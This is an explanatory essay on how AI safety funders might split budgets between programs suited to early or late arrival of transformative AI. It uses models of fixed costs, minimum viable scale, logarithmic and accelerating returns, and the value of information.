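# Fixed costs, minimum viable scale and increasing returns in AI safety research

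## How AI safety work depends on timelines and why it comes in lumps

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of it prepares for transformative AI, which would be powerful enough to change civilization, for instance by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Nobody knows when it will come, so researchers and funders plan around timeline scenarios, which are possible date ranges for its arrival. Work that suits an early arrival often differs from work that suits a late one. Much safety work also comes in lumps, meaning that an organization, laboratory or training program yields little until all its parts are in place.

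A hypothetical funder has $20 million to commit this year and two programs to choose from. An evaluation program would test models now in development for dangerous behavior, and would be useful if transformative AI arrives within about two years. A training program would turn students into researchers and give some of them a place to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It would be useful if transformative AI takes ten years or more. In spring, the funder leans towards an early arrival, but by autumn it leans that way less strongly. Should it move $2 million from the evaluation program to the training program, all of the money, or none?

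### How far apart the forecasts are

Informed people disagree widely about the dates. In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano is a pioneer of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would run events on Earth as humans do now, and that even a US president could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes that definition and Christiano's odds of "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. A week later Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the takeover risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*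 (Constantin, 2026) adds that Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published in June 2026, gives a much later date. It asked when most of its panelists would agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, although medians from separate questions do not strictly combine that way.

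The two forecasts concern different events. A takeover does not require a commercial product or a price ceiling, so a developer could lose control of its strongest system while keeping it in-house and never meet the panel's definition. The panel's milestone could also arrive with humans still in charge. The forecasts of 2050 and "within three years" therefore do not strictly contradict each other, though few people would hold both.

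The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before most of the events that alarmed Christiano, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks an AI model could complete with 80% success would be ones that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. This is some reason to think the same panel would give earlier dates now, but a funder can't infer from it how much earlier.

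One response is to use a probability distribution over timelines that is wide enough to include both views. The philosopher Toby Ord does this in *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. With a distribution this wide, each of the funder's programs has a real chance of being the one that matters.

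### Scenario weight

Probability alone does not settle where the money should go, because effort may do more good in one scenario than in another. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario turns out to be the real one, a usage that follows Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). A scenario's weight is its probability multiplied by its leverage. With invented numbers, suppose early arrival has a probability of 0.3 and a leverage of 2, while late arrival has a probability of 0.5 and a leverage of 1:

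early: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6; late: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The remaining 0.2 covers the years in between. The evaluation program ranks higher even though late arrival is more likely. If ten percentage points of probability move from early to late arrival, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6 and the ranking reverses.

Projects that take longer to pay off also lose more of their value, because transformative AI may arrive first. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a funder accepted Christiano's 50% chance instead, the book would keep at most about half. Founding a research field, doing foundational research and training students also take years to pay off, so they lose value in the same way.

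*Enough about AI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most timeline updates are irrelevant to decisions about a strong intervention, and that an intervention any small update can upset is probably too finicky to work on. This is fair for work that is useful across a wide range of dates, but it helps less with choosing between two specialized programs when the budget may not cover both.

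### Costs, thresholds and returns

Scenario weight is a good guide to small changes when each dollar achieves about as much as the one before. That condition often doesn't hold in AI safety work, and economists have terms for the ways it fails.

A fixed cost is one that a program incurs before it produces anything, whatever its later size, such as the cost of founding an organization. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London organization, built an alignment team of eight over four months. Arcadia applied for money from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and applied separately for computing power. It also paid 50 job applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. These tests cost about $10,000 in total, which is little compared with eight salaries, and the organizers'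 time was probably a larger expense. Arcadia also had a head start because it already existed and had worked with the institute before. A group without a parent organization must also sort out its governance, basic administration, internal coordination and order of hiring, the four areas where *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* finds that new groups stumble.

Founders can share some of this burden. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) lists incubators and fiscal sponsors. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that lets a new project use its legal status and does the project's bookkeeping.

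Computing power and access to models also bring fixed costs. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that EquiStamp, Chris Canal's evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To do so responsibly, the company would first have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws would cost at least $500,000 before any model took the test.

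Some fixed costs are also sunk costs, which the funder cannot recover if the program closes. A security certificate is one example because, unlike a server, it cannot be resold. In the discussion under *Model access for third parties* (2026), a member of an outside research team wondered whether to obtain SOC 2 certification, an audited standard for handling data securely, in the hope that AI developers would then give the team access to their private models. Another participant pointed out that this could easily fail, since Anthropic chose partners for early use of its Mythos model because they ran critical software, not because they had the best security. A team that had paid for certification to gain that access would not have received it and could not have recovered the money.

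Minimum viable scale is the smallest size at which a program produces useful results and can sustain itself. A training pipeline needs recruiters to find applicants, mentors to supervise them, computing power for their projects, and jobs or grants for those who finish. Without mentors, the recruiters' work is mostly wasted. To keep the pipeline running, the funder has to cover all of these parts every year.

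Access to models can also have a minimum of this kind. Outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and Axios found that some now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They cannot run a large evaluation in that time, however many staff they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Developers provide this access voluntarily, so a bigger grant may not get evaluators more of it.

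A group has increasing returns when each added unit of effort yields more than the one before. A theory group might work this way while it is small. A lone theorist has nobody to check a proof or point out that an idea failed years ago. Three theorists can form three pairs of collaborators and six can form fifteen, so opportunities for joint work grow faster than the group. Studies of "critical mass" in university research have tried to measure whether output grows with these opportunities. Most groups eventually reach diminishing returns, where each added unit of effort yields less than the one before, because the best problems already have someone working on them and meetings take up more of the week.

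Suppose the funder has $20 million a year to divide between two programs, each with a minimum viable scale of $12 million a year. An even split would leave both programs too small to work, so the best choice is to give everything to the program whose scenario has the larger weight. This is a corner solution, meaning a best allocation that gives some options nothing. Corner solutions can also occur without lumps. If every dollar did exactly as much as the last, the whole budget would still go to the scenario with the larger weight. Diminishing returns are what make splitting attractive.

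### Three sources of lumpiness

People who call research "lumpy" may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse. A program may have a set-up cost that it pays once. It may have a size below which its output is close to zero. Or its returns may accelerate, so that output rises faster than spending without any threshold. The table compares these cases for a funder who has $20 million in each of two years and gives both scenarios equal weight. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Beyond the lump itself, each $1 million buys one unit of output. In the accelerating case, output instead grows with the square of spending, scaled so that $20 million buys 20 units.

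| Source of lumpiness | Year 1: all to one program | Year 1: even split | Year 2: all to one program | Year 2: even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost of $4 million, paid once per program | 16 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| No output below $12 million a year | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Accelerating returns | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A set-up cost makes splitting the budget between two programs more expensive only in the first year. It is a reason to avoid opening and closing programs often, but not to underfund one of two programs that are already running. A minimum size makes the split less productive every year, but only while the budget is too small for both programs to reach it, and $24 million a year would be enough. Under accelerating returns, the split remains less productive even with a larger budget. At $24 million, one program would produce 28.8 units, while two equal programs would produce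 14.4 in total. This loss continues until returns stop accelerating, which in practice they must at some size.

Real programs combine fixed costs, a minimum viable scale and increasing returns, and these can look alike from outside. A new group that has published almost nothing after a year may still be setting up, in which case the funder should probably wait. If the group is below its minimum viable scale, waiting will not help, and the funder has to expand it or close it. If its returns are increasing, the next million may do more there than in a group that has published more.

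### Four positions

A funder can respond to changing forecasts in four ways. It can reweight, funding programs for several scenarios and moving effort between them in small steps as the scenario weights change. It can concentrate on the scenario with the largest weight and pivot if another overtakes it, closing or sharply cutting one program to build another. It can concentrate most of its money but also pay for a retained core in each deprioritized program, meaning the reduced staff, tools and agreements that allow the program to expand again. Or it can close deprioritized programs outright and restart them if they are needed, expecting that AI systems will by then do much of the rebuilding.

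The choice between these depends largely on how research programs respond to budget cuts. If a program that loses a tenth of its budget loses about a tenth of its output, reweighting does little harm. But if a program needs a critical mass, a series of small cuts can push it below that point without anyone having decided to close it.

Much also depends on the restart cost, the money and time needed to bring a closed or reduced program back to working size. A high restart cost produces hysteresis, meaning that a decision does not reverse when the conditions that caused it do. For example, the funder might close the training program when the probability of a late arrival falls to 30%, but not find it worth reopening until that probability passes 50%. The restart cost depends on what a program loses while it is shut, and how fast. A retained core is worth paying for only if it prevents much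 of that loss at a small fraction of the full budget, and a core that needs four-fifths of the old staff saves little. The funder could also close the program now and rebuild it later with AI labor. AI systems already write code and run experiments cheaply, but a restarted program would also need mentors, a funder's trust and a developer's permission to use its models, and it is much less clear that AI labor makes those any quicker to get.

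## The case for spreading effort and adjusting it gradually

The argument for gradual reweighting rests on diminishing returns. If returns diminish, a funder who is unsure about timelines has a reason to pay for the strongest projects in each scenario. When forecasts change, the funder has to reconsider only the weakest projects it still funds. How much money it should move depends on how fast returns diminish. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same benefit.

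### Why returns might be logarithmic

The theoretical argument comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* (2014), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns any area with many separate problems, such as a research field or a campaign for a range of policy changes. Each problem has a benefit and a difficulty, which is the work needed to solve it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems take 10 to 100 days of work as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single problem has a far larger benefit than the rest.

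Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. The batch of problems that take 100 to 1,000 days each requires about ten times as much work as the batch before it, because it has as many problems and each is about ten times harder. Its total benefit is about the same, since benefit doesn't depend on difficulty. Every tenfold increase in resources therefore adds one more batch, and every doubling adds the same fraction of a batch, so an extra dollar is worth half as much once total spending has doubled.

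Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of work and each later one takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. If researchers work on the easiest first, they finish 49 problems with 200 units of work, 62 with 400, 76 with 800 and 90 with 1,600, so each doubling of work adds 13 or 14 problems.

Real researchers only partly know which problems are easy and which are valuable, so Cotton-Barratt also looked at the two extremes. Researchers who know everything start with the problems with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and their returns are again roughly logarithmic over a central range. Researchers who know nothing work on all the problems in parallel, and their returns fall more slowly. In the spreadsheet, an extra unit of their work is worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, compared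 with a fifth on a logarithmic curve. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, its value falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 on the curve, but with 200 problems instead of 100 the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this departure matters much, because it arises from having fewer and fewer problems left to work on, and real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

The data support diminishing returns more strongly than they support any particular curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research progress as evidence for a logarithmic curve. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* shows that new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before a modest recovery. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds that research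 productivity falls by about 5% a year for crop yields and 6.8% a year for Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A 6.8% annual decline halves productivity about every ten years. Several curves would produce declines this steep, and none of the figures comes from AI safety.

### From returns to shares of a budget

If returns are logarithmic, the best split follows in a few lines. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the early and late scenarios, and x₁ and x₂ the money spent on each out of a budget B. The funder wants to maximize

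w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = B.

An extra dollar is worth w₁/x₁ in the first program and w₂/x₂ in the second. As long as these differ, the funder gains by moving a dollar towards the higher one, so at the best split they are equal. This gives

x₁ = B × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂),

and each scenario gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight. The step in the middle is a familiar one in philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) names "equalizing marginal philanthropic returns" as one of two frameworks behind that grantmaker's work on global health and wellbeing.

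Suppose the funder with $20 million gives the early scenario a weight of 0.6 in spring and the late one 0.4. The rule assigns $12 million to the evaluation program and $8 million to the training program. By autumn the weights are equal, so the funder should move $2 million from evaluation to training, leaving each program with $10 million. People who accept this model favor small steps because a modest change in the evidence calls for only a modest change in the budget.

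Returns may diminish faster or slower than logarithmically. Economists often describe this with a curvature η (eta), where the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/x^η and x is the amount already spent. Logarithmic returns have η = 1. By the same reasoning as before, each scenario gets a share proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/η, so small differences in weight matter more when η is lower.

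| Curvature η | Split at weights 0.6 and 0.4 ($ million) | Moved when the weights become equal ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 and 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 12.0 and 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 and 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.375 | 14.9 and 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.7 and 0.3 | 9.7 |

Nobody has measured η for AI safety. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and has since described its default view of grantmaking as logarithmic. In the post's model, a funder that halves the lowest cost-effectiveness it will accept can spend twice as much if η is 1, and more than six times as much if η is 0.375, because a lower η means there are more moderately good opportunities. Cotton-Barratt added in the comments that where other donors have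 already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones may all be about equally good. That would make the curve flatter, and a funder should then move more money for the same change in forecasts.

The logarithmic model also implies that small misallocations lose little value. If the weights become equal and the funder leaves its money at $12 million and $8 million, it loses about as much value as it would from a 2% budget cut, or $400,000. If the split were $14 million and $6 million, the loss would be about $1.7 million. A funder can therefore ignore most of the noise in forecasts and adjust its allocation occasionally. Because the gain from correcting a small misallocation is also small, moving the $2 million is not worthwhile if it costs more than $400,000 in severance, disrupted projects and staff time for each year that the new weights last.

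### Whose spending counts

The logarithm applies to a field's total spending on a problem, and a single funder usually provides only a small part of that. Suppose other donors already spend $30 million on evaluations and $10 million on training. The funder's $20 million brings the total to $60 million, of which the spring weights would put $36 million into evaluations and $24 million into training. The funder should then give $6 million to evaluations and $14 million to training, even though it considers the early scenario more important. In autumn, with equal weights, it should give everything to training, which is a corner solution. The same change in evidence now shifts $6 million of the funder's money instead of $2 million.

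A funder with a budget of $20 million is close to this position. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists expected 2026 giving of $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The smaller funder's budget is just over 1% of that total, too little to change the returns in a large area by much. Smooth reweighting is therefore better advice for the whole field than for each member. Individuals have even more reason to specialize. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that people at AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

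Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the field-wide version to AI safety. He compared work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that comes 20 to 70 years from then. The value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

- the probability of the soon scenario divided by that of the later one;
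- the usefulness of today's work if AI comes soon divided by its usefulness if AI comes later, which allows for people foreseeing the near future better;
- the total resources that the later problem will eventually receive divided by those that the soon problem will receive.

The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so extra work on the sooner problem came out about three times as valuable, even though that scenario looked much less likely. This is because people would have decades longer to work on the later problem. However, individual estimates of the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4, with the other two ratios at their medians, extra work on the later problem is more valuable.

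A second version assumed that work done today attracts more work in future, with both fields growing exponentially. It replaced the second and third ratios with past work on the later problem divided by past work on the problem of AI that comes soon, which had a median of 3. The result was 0.66, which makes the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions and concluded that neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. This supported a portfolio of separate efforts, with somewhat more work on AI that comes soon.

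The estimates are more than a decade old, and "soon" meant before 2035, so the numbers are no guide to a budget now. The structure is still useful for avoiding double counting. The logarithm already makes an extra dollar worth more where total spending is lower. Many people also give early scenarios high leverage because few others will have time to work on them. A funder who does this under the proportional rule counts the same effect twice and will put too much into the early scenario. Leverage in that rule should compare the scenarios at equal levels of spending. Cotton-Barratt also warned that both versions depend considerably on the logarithmic assumption.

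### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, makes a broader case for spreading effort. It argues that a large funder should put significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, such as the belief that the suffering of chickens matters nearly as much as that of people.

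Much of the argument is about diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good once the best opportunities had funding. Open Philanthropy uses this ratio in a footnote to show that spreading money can do more good even when one option is clearly better. Its example has ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one unit of money does X good in an ordinary worldview, putting one unit into each of the ten does 5X + 9X = 14X, while putting all ten units into the best one does 2 × 5X = 10X.

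An uneven split does better, though. Karnofsky's guess corresponds to a curvature of about 0.7. If that held at every level of spending, the rule above would give 53% of the money to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7X. Karnofsky did not recommend equal shares, and limited the argument to worldviews of reasonably similar expected value.

Option value, the benefit of being able to change course later, also bears on timelines. Karnofsky expected the organization's views to change over ten years and wanted experienced staff already in place in several causes, so that it could expand quickly in whichever then looked best. In his experience, a cause needed one full-time person and one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback, and additional staff usually added much less. This is a reason to keep some people in every program, even if funding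 were closely tied to the forecasts.

Karnofsky's advice to diversify was for large funders who were uncertain between several worldviews and faced strongly diminishing returns in each. He said it did not apply to somebody giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It restated the policy soon afterwards, and Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, listed a new explainer on the subject on December 19. It kept the policy but changed the order of the reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now gives moral philosophy as the most compelling reason, because worldviews may value such different things that no common scale can compare them. Diminishing returns come second, as a reason that would still apply if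 a common scale existed. The document still includes option value as a reason but no longer includes the numerical example.

The new leading reason for worldview diversification does little to justify applying it to timelines. Two people who disagree about whether transformative AI will come in 2028 or 2045 disagree about a fact, and they may want exactly the same outcome. A funder can compare the two scenarios on one scale, even if the numbers are very uncertain. The case for diversifying across timelines therefore has to rely on diminishing returns and option value, as in 2016.

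In 2016, Karnofsky thought that for the next decade or so, tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its AI safety commitments were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports finding many opportunities it is excited about, and names staff time as the main limit on further growth. A grantmaker's enthusiasm is not a measurement of results, and the field has grown a great deal since 2016. Still, the point at which returns diminish evidently changes, so a funder needs to revisit the spending ceiling for each program.

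The same post describes how Coefficient Giving spreads its effort. In 2025 it started a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams are organized by theme and hedge across timelines.

### Which AI safety work meets the conditions

Cotton-Barratt says that the logarithmic approximation can break down at the beginning or end of a field. In the 100-problem example, the first 10 units of work finish 8 problems and the first 20 finish 14, so doubling the work early on nearly doubles the output. Near the end, doubling the work from 1,600 units to 3,200 finishes only the last 10 problems. AI safety is far from running out of problems, but parts of it are new. In a new area, returns may hardly diminish, and under the rule, most of the money then goes to the scenario with the larger weight.

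This approach probably suits established technical research best. Longterm Wiki records a 2025 call for proposals that offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving that year, averaging under $2 million. A funder with a portfolio like this can cut the weakest few grants in one area and add a few in another. Even here, the assumption that returns diminish logarithmically is doubtful. If harder problems tend to be more valuable, as seems likely when they concern controlling the most capable systems, returns diminish more slowly. If benefit rose in exact proportion to difficulty, returns would not diminish at all.

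The assumption that no discovery dwarfs the rest may fail for theoretical work on alignment, where one proof or method could matter more than everything else in the area. For such cases Cotton-Barratt suggests the model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, in which a problem is completely solved once spending reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between $1 million and $1 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. The actual returns come in a single jump, but the expected returns are logarithmic. They are smooth only because the threshold is unknown, so this doesn't apply when the funder knows the threshold, as may happen with a program's minimum viable scale.

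The logarithmic argument fits the funder's two programs less well than it fits either kind of research, because it is about one-off problems that differ from one another. A training program repeats a similar task with each group of students, and its returns depend on the supply of mentors and jobs. An evaluation program solves some separate problems when it designs new tests, but then has to run them again on every new model. Returns to both programs may well diminish, but the argument gives no particular reason to expect them to diminish at the rate the $2 million answer requires.

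Gradual adjustment is also harder when individual grants are large. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million in global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and the largest in AI safety gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research. No funder can make a commitment like that in small steps, although a $1 billion budget absorbs it more easily than a small one would. The $20 million funder has a similar problem. It can cut $2 million from an evaluation program made up of a dozen grants to separate groups by not renewing two of them. If the program is a single laboratory, the same cut falls on shared staff and equipment, and the formula has no term for the fixed costs that remain.

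## The case for concentrating on one scenario

When programs have a fixed cost, spending the whole budget on one scenario can be better than splitting it. The proportional rule, which gives each scenario a share of the budget equal to its share of the weight, assumes that the first dollar in a program does more than any later one. If the first several million dollars produce nothing, the rule can leave one program or both too small to be useful. Whether this happens depends mostly on the size of the budget relative to the fixed cost.

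### A model with a fixed cost

Suppose the evaluation program and the training program each have a fixed cost of $8 million a year, and returns diminish after that. If x is a program's yearly funding in millions of dollars, its output is

f(x) = 0 when x is 8 or less,
f(x) = ln(1 + (x − 8)/4) when x is more than 8.

The figures are invented, and the shape of the curve matters more than its scale. The funder has $20 million and weights the early scenario at 0.6 and the late one at 0.4, so it wants to maximize 0.6 f(x₁) + 0.4 f(x₂).

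If the funder puts everything into the evaluation program, it has $12 million left after the fixed cost. Output is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the score is 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83. If the funder runs both programs, it pays the fixed cost twice and has only $4 million left. The best split is $3.2 million for evaluation and $0.8 million for training, which scores 0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.4 ln 1.2 = 0.43.

| Evaluation and training ($ million) | Score at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score at equal weights |
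|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 18 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 11.2 and 8.8 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

In spring, the proportional rule gives $12 million to evaluation and $8 million to training. This split scores about half as much as funding evaluation alone, because $8 million only covers the training program's fixed cost, so the program produces nothing. In autumn, when the weights are equal, a funder that has put everything into evaluation does worse if it moves $2 million to training. It should move either all of its money or none, and it has no reason to prefer one over the other.

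When the weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in the evidence can move the whole budget. At 0.51 to 0.49, the best choice is to put everything into evaluation, and at 0.49 to 0.51, everything into training. But a funder that stays with evaluation when its weight has slipped to 0.49 loses only 4%, scoring 0.68 instead of 0.71. If closing one program and building another costs more than that, the funder should wait for stronger evidence. The best allocation then depends partly on which program it already funds, an effect called hysteresis.

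Corner solutions can occur without a fixed cost, even when returns diminish. *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (2018) proves that a person dividing attention among items of unequal relevance can do best by ignoring the least relevant ones completely. In the funder's case, removing the fixed cost leaves output of ln(1 + x/4), and the best split at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is then $12.8 million and $7.2 million. The training program gets nothing only if its weight is below one-seventh, compared with one-half when there is a fixed cost.

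All of these scores are expected values, so they include no bonus for having something in place in every scenario. A funder with a $20 million budget can prepare for every scenario, but it gives up about half of the expected value by doing so. That is a large loss for one funder among many, since others may already be covering the late scenario. It would be easier to justify for someone who controlled all of the field's money.

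### How large the budget has to be

Now let the budget grow. Once both programs are past their fixed costs, an extra million dollars is worth w₁/(x₁ − 4) in the first and w₂/(x₂ − 4) in the second. Setting these equal gives the best split of a budget B, with weights that add up to 1:

x₁ = 4 + w₁(B − 8), x₂ = 4 + w₂(B − 8).

With $60 million and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives a split of $35.2 million and $24.8 million, close to the $36 million and $24 million under the proportional rule. The split scores 1.89, compared with 1.58 for putting all $60 million into evaluation.

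Somewhere between $20 million and $60 million, funding both programs overtakes funding one. The point where that happens depends on the weights.

| Weights | Both programs win above ($ million) | Best split just above that budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 27 | 13.7 and 13.7 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 35 | 19.9 and 14.6 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 47 | 31.0 and 15.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 71 | 54.1 and 16.5 |

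Even at equal weights, the funder needs about $27 million before a second program is worthwhile, although $16 million would cover both fixed costs. The second program should then start at roughly $14 million to $17 million, well above the $8 million minimum. The first program may also have to shrink sharply. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, evaluation's budget falls from nearly $35 million to about $20 million when the second program opens.

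In this model, the case for concentrating depends on the ratio of the budget to the fixed cost. If the fixed cost were $1 million and the rest of the curve shrank in proportion, the funder's $20 million would be 20 times the fixed cost. Its best split would then be $11.9 million and $8.1 million, almost exactly what the proportional rule recommends. People who agree about the mathematics and the forecasts may therefore still disagree about whether to concentrate, because they have different fixed costs in mind.

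### S-shaped and accelerating returns

A funder seldom knows the minimum size of a program exactly. If it thinks the minimum is near $8 million, expected output follows an S-curve as funding grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, rather than turning sharply at $8 million. *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) works out how to divide a fixed budget between projects with curves like this. One of its examples is research and development, for which it cites a 1983 study of 4,274 lines of business in which the chance of obtaining any patent followed an S-curve as research spending rose.

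The main result from Bobtcheff and colleagues is that if the budget is below the smallest size at which any project's output per dollar is highest, all of it should go to one project. In the fixed-cost model that size is about $18.4 million. Concentration can still be best above this threshold, as it is with the funder's $20 million. For two identical projects, they also show that an even split is never best when the budget is less than twice the amount at which the output curve is steepest. Once an even split becomes best, it stays best at every larger budget.

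Between these points, the best allocation can change erratically. In one of their examples, a larger project needs twice as much money as a smaller one to reach the same point on its curve, and then produces 1.8 times as much. When the budget is low, the smaller project gets all of it. As the budget grows, the larger project gets some of the money and then all of it, and the smaller project gets funding again only when the budget is larger still. So a funder with a growing budget may be right to close a good small program and later reopen it, even if its forecasts haven't changed. The model leaves out the cost of closing and reopening a program, which in practice would often rule this out.

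As long as returns accelerate, they favor putting the whole budget into one program, however large the budget is. Suppose a program's output is its funding in millions of dollars raised to the power 1.5. If evaluation has a weight of 0.6 and a second program has a weight of 0.4, spending $20 million on evaluation scores 53.7, while giving evaluation $12 million and the other program $8 million scores 34.0. With equal weights, an even split produces 29% less than funding one program, whether the budget is $20 million or $2 billion.

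The usual advice to equalize marginal returns also fails badly here. Marginal returns are equal when evaluation gets $6.2 million and training gets $13.8 million, but this split scores 29.8, the lowest of any, because each program would do better with more money and the one with the higher weight gets the smaller share. A funder that concentrates for this reason should have some evidence that the program's returns are still accelerating.

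### When a little research changes nothing

A small program that produces information can have little value even if it has no fixed cost. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If a larger amount is useful under these conditions, marginal value must rise over some range, so information has increasing returns there.

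In the simplest case, a funder chooses between a few options. Suppose the $20 million funder can commission a study of timelines before it chooses a program. The two scenarios have equal leverage, so it weights them by probability alone. It gives early arrival a 60% chance, and will switch from evaluation to training only if that falls below 50%. A study that will move the forecast by five or ten points, up or down with equal chance, is worthless to this funder because it will choose evaluation either way. A study that will move the forecast by 20 points, to 80% or 40%, raises the expected score by 0.14, or about a sixth.

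A funder that adjusts its budget gradually has a milder form of the same problem. With logarithmic returns and a forecast of 50%, a study that moves the forecast by five percentage points in either direction is worth about as much as an extra $100,000 in the budget. One that moves it by ten points is worth about $400,000. Doubling the movement quadruples the benefit because small errors in the split do little harm.

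This produces increasing returns if doubling the spending moves the forecast twice as far. But if the study consists of independent samples, moving the forecast twice as far takes about four times as many, so the gradual funder gets roughly constant returns from the start. The all-or-nothing funder still gains little from its first few samples, because they will almost never move its forecast from 60% to below 50%.

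*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) gives more general conditions under which the marginal value of information starts at zero. The best action has to change smoothly as beliefs change, and information must not arrive too quickly as the amount rises from zero. The first condition fails when the decision-maker is indifferent between two options, because even a slight hint is then useful. The $20 million funder therefore gets the most from a small study when its weights are equal. The second fails when a little effort brings a small chance of a conclusive answer, which makes that effort valuable from the first hour. Chade and Schlee call their conditions strong. They also found that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any general model, and built an example in which the value of information keeps rising at an increasing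 rate as the number of independent samples grows.

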